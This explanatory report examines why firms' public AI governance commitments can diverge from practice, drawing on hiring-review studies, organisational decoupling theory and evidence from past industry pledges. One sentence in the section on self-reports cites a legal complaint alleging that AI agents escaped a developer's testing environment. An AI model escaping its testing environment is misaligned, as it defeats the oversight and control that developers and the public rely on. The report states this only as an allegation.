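# Gaps between stated AI governance commitments and actual practice inside firms

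## What counts as a gap between an AI commitment and practice?

A firm's AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks it uses to decide how to build or use artificial intelligence. Many firms describe these arrangements in public by publishing AI principles, signing pledges or answering surveys about their safeguards. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies, of which 43.7 per cent publicly communicate an AI strategy and 12.4 per cent report a policy of having a human oversee AI systems. These figures measure what companies say they do. How closely their practice matches is harder to establish, partly because a firm can fall short of its statements in several different ways.

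A *commitment* is a firm's public statement that it will take, or refrain from, some action concerning AI. A *policy* is a written internal rule for staff. A *control* is a specific step to prevent, detect or correct a problem, such as a compulsory test before release. *Practice* is what staff and systems actually do, whatever the policy. In the broadest sense, a *gap* exists when practice falls short of the commitment or fails to produce the effect the firm promised.

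### From words to effect

Six steps lead from a promise to a safer outcome:

1. The firm makes a public commitment.
2. Managers write a policy that applies it to particular staff and systems.
3. The firm assigns people and a budget to the policy.
4. Staff carry out the control that the policy requires.
5. The control changes some decisions.
6. The changed decisions reduce the risk.

A gap can open at any stage between a commitment and daily practice. Some commitments fail at the outset because they are too vague to break. A firm that says it "values fairness", for example, has not ruled anything out. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) treats principles as precursors to policies, which prescribe concrete actions. It also reports a common criticism that companies find principles easy to write and hard to uphold because nothing ties them to specific practices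 or goals. At a later stage, a firm may have a written policy but nobody in post to apply it. Organisational researchers call this separation of formal policy from daily work *decoupling*.

The last two steps can also diverge, since a reviewer who reversed one decision in ten at random would change many decisions without making anyone safer. The chain also doesn't always begin with a public promise. Some firms run good controls that they never mention, and an outsider who reads only their websites will underestimate them.

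### Eight seconds per application

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications for 100 graduate posts. These figures come from an example in *Key findings* by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator; the rest of the case is invented. The employer uses software that scores every application and recommends an interview or a rejection. On its careers page, it promises that a person reviews each application before any rejection, and its hiring manual makes this a rule for staff. It pays a reviewer, who has eight seconds per file. She opens every file, looks at the score and clicks to confirm it, and she has never overruled the software.

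A researcher sends the employer a survey with one question for each step. The employer can truthfully answer that it has publicly committed to human review, has a written policy, has assigned staff and budget, and has a person review every application. It must answer "no" to the fifth question, whether review has ever changed a decision. The sixth asks whether review has spared any good candidate a wrongful rejection, and the employer has no evidence that it has. A researcher who asked only the first four questions would record that the firm has complete human oversight.

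The problem in this case starts with how much time the employer budgets for review. Reviewing 10,000 files at eight seconds each takes about 22 hours, or roughly three working days. At five minutes each, it takes 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work. An employer could budget either amount and still say that it has assigned staff to human review.

A reviewer who never overrules the software may still be doing a real review, since even a careful reviewer would confirm every score if the software made no mistakes. To find out, someone would have to add files with known errors to the queue, or have a second person read a random sample slowly and count the disagreements. If the second reviewer found three wrongful rejections in a hundred files, and the first had found none in 10,000, the review would be taking place but having no effect.

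### Human review in real hiring

The ICO found a similar pattern among real employers in *Recruitment rewired* (2026), which draws on evidence gathered from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their tools only supported human decisions, since hiring managers looked at the scores and picked candidates by hand, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. Its test is whether a person can have real influence over a decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

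These employers volunteered to talk, and the ICO stresses that it did not conduct an audit or investigation, so its findings cannot show how common the problem is across the economy. They do show that a firm can be sincerely wrong about its own controls, which affects how survey figures should be read. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 Resume Builder figure that only 21 per cent of companies reject applicants without human review, and infer that people and AI often make hiring decisions together. But most of the employers that spoke to the ICO would presumably have counted themselves among the other 79 per cent.

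Very short reviews have been reported outside hiring too. ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, according to Becker's in *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*. Cigna replied that the press had grossly mischaracterised a simple tool for speeding up payments to physicians. A judge later ruled on a motion to dismiss the resulting lawsuit, but Courthouse News explains that the court does not decide the merits at that stage.

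More time per file would help less than one might expect. Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to pick three of five candidates for interview, with four minutes per round, or at most 48 seconds per résumé. In some rounds, a simulated AI's recommendations favoured one racial group. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they chose the AI's favoured group up to 90 per cent of the time. Under certain conditions, even participants who thought the recommendations poor or unimportant followed the bias.

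*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, describes an experiment in which human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow a system that ignored fairness as one designed to be fair. In interviews, professionals often put the company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that staff need clearer guidelines on when to override the AI.

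Still, human review can make an AI's output fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruiters searching for candidates by hand, an AI recommending candidates, and recruiters choosing from the AI's recommendations. On the study's measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, the AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The score rose to 0.791 after recruiters chose among them, close to the 0.813 for searching by hand. The fairest results came when recruiters looked at the recommendations first and then searched for themselves. Being free to search beyond the AI's list may partly explain why these results differ from those of the résumé experiment, whose participants were given only five candidates. The words "a human reviews the output" can therefore describe a control that corrects the AI's errors or one that passes them along.

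### Developers and deployers

Hiring software usually involves two companies. A *developer* builds AI models, and a *deployer* uses them in its own business. The ICO had noted in earlier work that many providers of recruitment tools did not design or market their scores for making decisions, but its talks with employers suggest that some use them to make decisions anyway. A developer can therefore say in good faith that its product supports human judgement while its customers let the product replace that judgement. In the ICO's view, the developer's staff do not provide meaningful review by helping to design a scoring model, because they finish that work long before anyone decides about a particular candidate.

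Developers of the most capable models also make commitments in a *safety framework*, their published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *California SB 53* (2025), a law listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a framework. This duty applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. The separate verbs are useful because a company could easily publish a framework it had not implemented.

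The six steps apply here as they do in hiring. The control might be a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the changed decision might be a postponed release. The same ambiguity arises if a developer's tests have never delayed a release. The models may have been safe, the tests may have been too weak to find anything, or managers may have released the models despite the results.

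### Five kinds of gap

Gaps also differ in how they arise. In the simplest case, the firm never puts its policy into effect. The employer publishes its promise and writes the manual, but the software keeps sending rejections that nobody reviews.

Perhaps more often, a firm applies a policy in only some units. The employer might review graduate applications carefully but leave warehouse applications to the software. A manager at head office who knows only the graduate scheme could then honestly give a misleading answer about the whole company. The ICO found a similar inconsistency within single recruitment rounds. A manager considered the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate was rejected with a mouse click because of a low score.

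Firms also break policies by mistake. Suppose a software update causes an employer's system to send out two weeks of rejections before the reviewer sees them. The employer had a policy, staff and a working control, but the control failed. It is then useful to know whether anyone noticed, and whether the employer told the candidates and reopened the files. Outsiders should be a little wary of claims that a breach was a mistake, because a firm has every reason to describe a neglected policy as an unlucky lapse.

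The eight-second review is a fourth kind of gap, in which staff carry out a policy but it has no effect. This gap is hard to detect from the paperwork because the log will list 10,000 completed reviews.

Finally, a firm can withdraw a commitment without announcing it. The employer deletes the sentence from its careers page and stops the reviews. A visitor who compares the current page with current practice will find no gap, because seeing the change requires an older copy of the page.

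Openly revising a commitment is different from breaking it. If the employer announces that from next month a person will review only borderline applications, and explains why, applicants and regulators can object, and they know which standard applies on which date. SB 53 writes this distinction into law by requiring a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An open revision can still lower the standard, so a firm may fully comply with a promise it has already weakened. Anyone who checks a firm's conduct therefore has to judge it against the version in force at the time, even if the firm has since revised it, and separately check whether successive versions have become weaker.

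### Self-reports and the people who rely on them

Most of what outsiders know about these steps comes from the firms. A *self-report* is any account that a firm or its staff give of the firm's own conduct. The three kinds are published documents, such as annual reports, AI principles and safety frameworks; survey answers that managers or other employees give to pollsters or researchers; and self-assessments, in which a firm rates its own arrangements against a checklist or standard.

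Some of these sources cover more steps of the chain than others. The invented employer's careers page shows only the commitment. Its survey answers can cover the first four steps. A self-assessment could cover more, because the employer can count how often its reviewer overruled the software, but only if somebody chooses to count. The ICO's findings on data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation must examine the risks of its own data use, are discouraging. Some employers had not completed one before they began processing applicants' data, and many of the assessments it reviewed fell short of the legal minimum. A few employers did regularly check their hiring outcomes for bias, which is the sort of evidence needed for the last step.

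Investors and governments nonetheless have to use such material. Ten investors that manage $1.2 trillion support the data project behind the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO figures. The Swiss asset manager ESG-AM uses the data to help decide which companies to question about AI, but cautions that voluntary disclosure does not in itself ensure that information is complete, accurate or verified.

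Governments must decide whether voluntary safety measures are enough or the law must require them. California's legislators acknowledged that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all developers reported consistently and sufficiently, so they made reporting compulsory. They also banned large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about compliance with their own frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* now alleges in court that OpenAI publicly promised strict control and constant oversight of its experimental tests, then ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped the testing environment.

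## Why do organisations adopt policies they do not carry out?

Organisational sociologists have argued since the 1970s that a firm can gain from having a policy whether or not anyone follows it, and that the gap between policy and practice can last for years without anyone intending to deceive.

### Legitimacy and daily work

The classic work on this question is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Earlier theorists mostly assumed that organisations write rules and draw up charts to coordinate work, but field researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules and did not carry out decisions. Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why formal structure spreads without assuming that it works.

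Meyer and Rowan's explanation starts with the ideas people in modern societies share about what a well-run organisation should contain, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They call these ideas myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking what they achieve, though some may well work. An organisation with the expected parts looks responsible to investors, courts and its own staff, who are then more willing to support it and less likely to question it. An organisation without them risks looking negligent, so a No Smoking sign helps protect a firm even if nobody enforces the ban. Similarly, an econometric forecast can reassure investors who never read it.

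Trouble starts when the expected structure meets the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, as when a government curriculum doesn't suit the pupils in the room. Different outsiders also demand incompatible things, and keeping up appearances costs money. Meyer and Rowan consider four ways out and think each is only a partial solution:

- An organisation can refuse the expected structure, but it then loses support.
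- It can follow the rules rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, who soon notice that it can't deal with them.
- It can admit that its structure doesn't fit its work, which destroys the legitimacy it wanted.
- It can promise reform, but this concedes that the present arrangement is not legitimate.

The more stable solution, called decoupling, is to keep both the structure and the working routines but loosen the connection between them. Managers delegate the work to professionals and avoid observing it. They state goals vaguely and measure activity instead of results. A hospital, for example, reports how many patients it treated and pays little attention to how many it cured. Staff settle the remaining conflicts informally.

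A manager who inspected closely would produce a record of every place where practice departs from the rule. Checking also tells staff that somebody doubts their competence or honesty, which lowers morale. Managers therefore inspect as little as they can, or make inspection a formality. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees also accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because relying on settled categories is more predictable than relying on what an inspection might find.

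People assume, without inspecting, that everyone else is doing their job. Meyer and Rowan call this confidence "in no way fraudulent", since staff who believe in an organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. They take no position on whether society is better or worse off as a result. The invented employer with the eight-second reviews fits their description closely.

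Meyer and Rowan expect an organisation's formal structure and actual work to match closely where outsiders can easily judge the product. Customers can inspect a car, for example, but can't inspect a school's graduates in the same way. They also expect organisations in one industry to look alike on paper but differ in practice. At least the first part of this prediction seems to hold for AI governance. Smith and colleagues report that AI principles from different institutions and countries have converged on fairness, safety, accountability, privacy and transparency. This is weak support for the theory because principles would also converge if these were simply sensible things to want.

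### Incentive plans that granted nothing

Meyer and Rowan developed their argument from qualitative work on schools, which could not show how common decoupling was or which organisations were prone to it. Two management scholars, James Westphal and Edward Zajac, studied policies that leave numerical records. They began with long-term incentive plans, which pay a chief executive only if the company meets performance targets over several years. Shareholders liked these plans, but executives had reason to dislike them because they put pay at risk.

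Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied 570 large US corporations. Many announced a long-term incentive plan for their chief executive and then granted little or nothing under it. This was more common where the chief executive was powerful and where the company had been performing poorly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans, while later adopters more often seemed to want the legitimacy of having one.

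The benefits of an unused plan turned out to be considerable. For *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), Westphal and Zajac followed 408 companies, which adopted 197 plans between 1985 and 1991. In 102 cases, the company granted nothing. Every company that did make grants began at the time of adoption, so a plan that started out unused stayed unused for as long as they looked. They then compared share prices around each announcement with what market movements would have predicted:

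| Period around the announcement | Extra return, plans used | Extra return, plans never used |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| 11 days | 2.12% | 1.79% |
| 31 days | 0.86% | 1.15% |
| About 13 months | 1.59% | 1.96% |

Investors rewarded the announcement about equally whether or not the company went on to use the plan, and the gain had not faded a year later. How the company described the plan mattered more than whether it used it. Among plans that companies never used, the two-day gain was 2.83 per cent if the company told shareholders that the plan would align the chief executive's interests with theirs, and 1.37 per cent if it did not. Unused plans raised share prices even at companies where large institutional investors held a lot of stock.

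An unused plan also relieved pressure for other reforms. Investors at the time wanted companies to stop letting the chief executive chair the board that supervises him. In the three years after adopting a plan it never used, a company had less than half the odds of making that change that a company with no plan had. (Plans in real use had a similar effect, which is easier to defend, since the company had at least made one of the two reforms.)

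### Share buybacks

*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examines share buyback plans, in which a company announces that it will buy some of its own stock. Investors tend to read the announcement as a sign of confidence and as evidence that managers will return spare cash instead of spending it on empire-building. The plan states how many shares the company may buy but not when. The 412 firms in the sample adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. In each year that a plan was open, a firm bought on average 9 per cent of the shares available under it.

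Westphal and Zajac found that firms bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board, measured partly by how many directors had joined after him. Firms also bought back less when they shared directors with companies that had not carried out their own buybacks or incentive plans, and this effect was stronger under a powerful chief executive. A firm that had not carried out its own incentive plan was more likely to neglect its buyback too. Executives apparently learn, from their own experience or from other boards, that they can adopt a policy without carrying it out, and then do so again.

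Westphal and Zajac say that internal politics strongly predicts decoupling, but their estimates are modest. When the chief executive's power is one standard deviation higher, firms buy back about 0.4 percentage points less a year, against an average of 9. Firms linked to others that bought nothing buy back another two points less than firms linked to others that completed their buybacks.

Another reason buybacks are weaker evidence than incentive plans is that an authorisation without dates is not quite a promise, and a company may find that it needs the cash for a lawsuit or a price war. In *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), the finance professor David Ikenberry accepts that some companies announce programmes they never plan to pursue, but calls these rare and says most have sound economic motives. Many companies buy far less than they announced, but it may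 be that few of them were lying when they announced it. Failing to carry out an incentive plan is harder to excuse, because the company needed only to make a grant.

### When having the policy becomes the proof

Written policies can satisfy courts as easily as they satisfy shareholders. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to civil rights legislation. Westphal and Zajac cite a case she and her colleagues reported, in which the affirmative action officer at a small liberal arts college issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while retaining discretion over hiring and promotion.

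Edelman's wider argument, known as legal endogeneity, is that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it regulates. US law banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers responded by creating visible evidence of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel specialists and lawyers recommended these to one another as good practice, until most large employers had them. Judges deciding whether an employer had behaved reasonably then began to look for these structures, often without asking whether they worked. In 1998, for example, the US Supreme Court allowed employers to defend some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care, and a complaints procedure became standard evidence of it.

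Meyer and Rowan had noted that courts' ideas of negligence and prudence push organisations to adopt formal structures. Edelman adds that these structures also change the courts' ideas. The gap between policy and practice may then go unnoticed even though practice has not changed, because having the policy has become the standard. The same could happen with ethics boards and risk assessments under AI laws that require "reasonable" or "appropriate" safeguards.

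### Policies that staff follow to no effect

The problem discussed so far, in which nobody carries out the policy, is called policy–practice decoupling. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that it obscures a more common and more consequential problem, means–ends decoupling, in which staff carry out the policy but it does little for the purpose that justified it. In the six steps from promise to safer outcome, policy–practice decoupling occurs at or before the fourth step, where staff carry out the control, and means–ends decoupling occurs after it.

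Bromley and Powell argue that once auditors, journalists and rating agencies ask whether a firm follows its own policy, an ignored policy looks like a moral failure and no longer earns legitimacy, so firms put the policy into effect. But auditors can check whether staff completed a form much more easily than whether the form did any good. Monitoring therefore closes the gap between policy and practice but not the gap between practice and results. Bromley and Powell expect organisations in this position to develop more complicated internal structures, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their core goals.

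According to Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Bromley and Powell expect organisations to adopt policies they do not carry out when outcomes are hard to measure, people inside the organisation champion an outside cause, and the surrounding rules and expectations are fragmented. Ali, Christin and colleagues consider AI ethics a good candidate for this gap between policy and practice.

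Bromley and Powell's claim that means–ends decoupling has become the more common form rests on a review of earlier research, not a count of both forms over time. Some evidence suggests that scrutiny restrains exaggeration. Brandtner (2021) compared non-profits' survey answers about their management practices with five million words of text from their websites, and found that professionalism and evaluation kept organisations from embellishing, though mismatches remained frequent. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for research on what companies' social responsibility activities do for society and the environment, not only on whether companies implement them. If Bromley and Powell are right, surveys could show a growing number of firms carrying out AI controls while the harms remain unchanged.

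### Muddling through

Decoupling can happen without a company-wide plan, even though the share price results make it look like a strategy. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews, 169 with executives and 190 with stakeholders outside the firms. They found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without central coordination, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes intended and sometimes unplanned.

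A company can break its own policy even when every office is honestly trying to follow it. For example, headquarters might publish a rule on testing AI tools before use. The German office applies it to software it buys, the Brazilian office applies it only to software it builds, and a third office still follows last year's draft. A regulator then asks for something different. Crilly and colleagues describe this sort of gap between policy and practice, known as decoupling, as a product of organisational learning under stakeholder demands that, like AI rules in recent years, are inconsistent and change quickly.

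Organisations can adopt the same policy for different reasons. *Decoupling revisited* examines why a random sample of 200 US non-profits adopted strategic planning. Directors' reasons fell into three groups: associational, managerial and opportunistic. Some organisations adopted planning only symbolically. Counting the organisations that had a strategic plan would not have revealed these differences.

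Whether a gap is intended or accidental matters when a firm is accused of *ethics washing*, which means using statements about ethics to gain reputation without changing conduct. Smith and colleagues associate it with cheap, low-risk activities such as writing high-level principles, but add that these activities are not wrong in themselves and become ethics washing when the firm fails to turn the principles into regular practice. That test can't separate a cynical firm from a disorganised one. An outsider who finds a neglected policy has shown decoupling, but to show ethics washing they also need evidence of what the firm hoped to gain, such as a communications plan for a policy that has no budget.

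### Promises that pull practice along

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue that a difference between what a company says about its social responsibility and what it does can help it improve. Announcing more than it already does gives a company a public goal, and staff and critics can quote the announcement back at it. For example, an engineer who wants to delay a release for further tests can point to her employer's published safety framework. Without one, she would have only her own opinion to offer. On this view, punishing every shortfall would be a mistake, because it would teach firms to promise less.

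Researchers differ on whether announcing a reform increases or relieves the pressure on a firm to change. Meyer and Rowan thought that promising reform was a poor strategy because it makes the current arrangement look illegitimate, and Christensen and his co-authors in effect rely on the discomfort this creates. Westphal and Zajac's study of incentive plans suggests that announcements relieve pressure. Investors rewarded the promise and then pushed less for other reforms, and practice never caught up. But those plans are a hard test of aspirational talk, because the executive whose pay the promise would have put at risk often had power over the board that was supposed to keep it.

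According to Smith and colleagues, *recoupling*, the later alignment of practice with a policy that was at first only formal, typically requires either outside pressure for accountability, such as regulation or audits, or commitment from senior management. Ideally, the firm then builds one or both into its internal incentives. They cite a 2022 study by Sloane and Zakrzewski of German start-ups that put ethical AI practices into effect. These firms treated ethics as a collective as well as an individual responsibility and relied on group decision-making, which is already part of German corporate governance but may not be established elsewhere.

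### Telling the explanations apart

At any one date, all these accounts can look the same from outside, because in each there is a policy and practice falls short of it. They differ mainly in what they predict will happen next.

| Explanation | Expected course of the gap | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (Meyer and Rowan) | Stays open while outsiders accept the policy at face value | Managers avoid collecting data on results |
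| Executives' interests (Westphal and Zajac) | Stays open while the people whom the policy would bind control it | The gap narrows when the board gains power |
| Muddling through (Crilly and colleagues) | Varies between units and shifts with outside demands | Managers correct a failure once they learn of it |
| Aspirational talk (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen) | Narrows after the promise, even without enforcement | Staff cite the promise in disputes and win |
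| Recoupling | Narrows after new enforcement or a change at the top | Practice follows the new incentives, not the original promise |
| Means–ends decoupling (Bromley and Powell) | Practice catches up, but outcomes do not improve | Completed checks rise while harms stay level |

How managers react when told about the gap is probably the best evidence of why it exists. Managers who let it develop through disorganisation should welcome the news, at least if the gap is cheap to close. Managers who benefit from it have reason to narrow the policy, cast doubt on whoever reported the gap or stop measuring. Observing these reactions requires dated internal records from the same firm, such as budgets, test logs and minutes, rather than a survey that asks many firms one question once.

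Several explanations may also apply to the same firm at different times. A firm could at first fail to carry out a policy because of honest confusion, then leave the gap in place because an executive discovers that nobody outside the firm minds.

### Which conditions hold for AI safety work?

*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review chapter, says that organisations decouple policy from practice when outside demands conflict with each other or with the organisation's work. Together with the studies above, this suggests four conditions that make decoupling more likely: strong outside pressure to have a policy, conduct that outsiders can't easily observe, burdensome compliance, and weak advocates inside the firm.

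The best-known AI developers face strong pressure from legislators, journalists and investors. Pressure on companies that only use AI is less consistent. Few of the companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data report a policy of human oversight, so most have not yet felt enough pressure to publish even a formal policy. If the pattern Westphal and Zajac found among incentive plans carries over, firms that adopt such a policy late, once it has become standard, will be the most likely to leave it unused.

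Firms' conduct is hard to observe almost everywhere in AI. Smith and colleagues note that a lack of transparency about models and tools prevents audits and public scrutiny. Safety work is also hard to judge by its results, because it succeeds when accidents don't happen. A firm may go a year without an accident whether it ran its tests well or skipped them.

The cost of compliance depends on the control. Publishing principles costs very little. An internal audit costs more, and Smith and colleagues report that fewer organisations seem to carry one out. Delaying a product can be very expensive in a company that prizes speed to market. Firms are therefore likely to keep the commitments that cost little and neglect those that would delay a launch. A simple count of kept commitments would then overstate how well they comply.

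The AI ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed generally had their coworkers' agreement but lacked authority and resources. Smith and colleagues add that firms rarely turn leaders' support into concrete incentives or performance measures.

The conditions do not hold equally for every control, even within one firm. A bank loses money if its credit model misjudges borrowers, so it has its own reason to test the model properly. A developer also suffers if someone steals its model. But when hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant bears most of the loss, and the employer may never learn of the mistake. The theory predicts that practice will stay closer to policy for controls that protect the firm than for those that protect other people. Researchers could test this by comparing controls within a single company, which would hold size, culture and leadership constant.

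### A theory that can explain too much

Researchers describe outside pressure as both a cause of decoupling and a cure for it. When pressure rises, they call the result policy–practice decoupling if practice doesn't change, recoupling if it does, and means–ends decoupling if practice changes but outcomes do not. Part of the contradiction disappears when they distinguish pressure to *have* a policy, which a firm can satisfy with a document, from pressure to *show* that the policy is in use. But if they decide which kind of pressure was present only after seeing the result, they can make any result fit.

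Brandtner's non-profits show how far this can stretch. Ratings led some of them to play down management practices that they did have. An institutional theorist can explain exaggeration as a bid for legitimacy, and can explain this modesty in the same way by supposing that the audience wanted something else. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) asked in the title of a commentary on means–ends decoupling, *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*

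The best way to test an explanation of why firms neglect a policy is to predict in advance which firms will do so. Westphal and Zajac did this for incentive plans, and their data did not support a few of their predictions. For example, they expected neglect to spread between companies linked only through the board of the same bank or other financial institution, but found no significant effect. A comparable study of AI would pick one control, such as a required test before release, and predict which kinds of firm would skip it. It would then need records of the tests themselves, since firms that skipped them may have the same written policy as firms that ran them.

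## What happened when researchers checked other corporate pledges against records?

Researchers seldom see the records needed to check AI companies' pledges, but in other industries they have compared firms' pledges with data on pollution, staffing and carbon emissions. Most of this work is research on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which is what companies do about social and environmental problems beyond what the law requires. Firms that made a pledge often behaved no better than similar firms that made none, and sometimes worse, although a few programmes changed their members' behaviour.

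### A pledge after Bhopal

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for falling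 short.

The codes specified what firms had to set up but let them decide what results to aim for. The pollution prevention code, for example, called for ongoing reductions in waste but did not specify how large they should be. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

The Bhopal disaster, which prompted the industry's pledge, also led Congress to pass a law in 1986 that makes larger factories report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. The EPA publishes these reports as the Toxics Release Inventory, which researchers can use to check the pledge.

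King and Lenox used these data for 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and product line would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level. They then compared how quickly members and non-members of the programme improved.

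Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. It is easier to see in total releases, where the yearly rate of reduction after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members were getting cleaner, but hardly any faster than before they made the pledge.

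When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the estimate was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left the programme during the period. They therefore advise caution about concluding that the programme slowed its members' progress, but are more confident that it did not speed it up.

### Why firms with worse records may join

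Comparing members with non-members can mislead because firms choose whether to join. King and Lenox found that firms with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were firms in dirtier lines of business. Such firms have more to gain from joining because they can learn from cleaner companies and, after an accident, cite their membership as evidence that they were not negligent.

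Suppose that dirty plants release 100 tonnes a year, clean ones release 40, and a programme has no effect. If four in five members are dirty but only one in five non-members is, members will average 88 tonnes and non-members 52, so the programme will look harmful. Even if it cut every member's releases by a fifth, members would still average about 70 tonnes, more than non-members.

Comparing rates of improvement doesn't fully solve what researchers call the selection problem. If a programme attracts dirty plants that have cheap improvements left to make, it will look effective even if it does nothing. But if those plants are dirty because their processes are hard to clean up, a useful programme will look useless. Researchers can't tell in advance which way this will bias the result.

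Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to get around this problem using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for what economists call an instrument, a factor that would make a firm more likely to join the programme without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local politics force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly affect a plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant changes after Dow joins for that reason, the programme is a plausible cause.

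By this method, plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership offset roughly four years of typical reductions.

That figure depends on the assumption that plants in the same firm don't share what they learn, which is a strong assumption for a chemical company. The estimate also changed between versions of the study. The earlier version, with 2,735 plants, found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some of its models. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average, and that finding is more secure than the estimated increase.

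The Toxic Release Inventory is also self-reported, since factories supply the numbers. King and Lenox acknowledge that Responsible Care members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their releases more carefully. The inventory is still better evidence than the reports firms sent to their trade association, because the law requires both members and non-members to report, and nobody compiles the inventory to show that Responsible Care works.

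### Fewer accidents

The same two economists reached a different conclusion about safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. They used regulatory pressure over pollution as an instrumental variable, arguing that it affects a firm's decision to join but not its accident rate. This argument is open to doubt, because equipment a firm installs to cut emissions might also make a plant safer.

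If both results are right, Responsible Care improved its members' record on accidents but failed on routine emissions. This fits the prediction that firms follow policies more closely when the policies protect the firm. An explosion destroys the owner's plant and may kill its workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm people living nearby. Researchers who had measured only accidents would have judged the programme a success.

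### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched its Global Compact in 2000 to persuade companies to respect human rights, labour standards and the environment, and added a tenth principle, against corruption, in 2004. A company joins by sending a letter of support from its chief executive, and must then report on its progress each year. The Compact does not verify the reports, and during most of the 2000s it removed companies only after they had failed to submit one for several years. Its founders intended this because they wanted companies with serious problems to join, learn from the others and improve.

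Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested whether that happened among 2,950 publicly traded US firms from 2000 to 2010. They measured conduct using ratings from KLD, a research firm that scored companies for investors. KLD gave each company points for "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and for "concerns", such as hazardous waste or a labour controversy in its supply chain. Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as easy to acquire and concerns as hard to remove. They cite earlier research in which KLD's environmental concerns correlated with actual pollution and legal compliance, but its strengths correlated with neither.

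Firms that joined already had more concerns than other firms, so Berliner and Prakash compared the change in each member's ratings after joining with the change among non-members over the same years (differences-in-differences). Members gained about 1.1 more strengths than non-members, but also 0.5 more concerns. That increase in concerns is large, given that 83 per cent of the ratings in the sample recorded none. When Berliner and Prakash compared each member only with five firms of similar size and profit in the same sector, the increase was about half as large.

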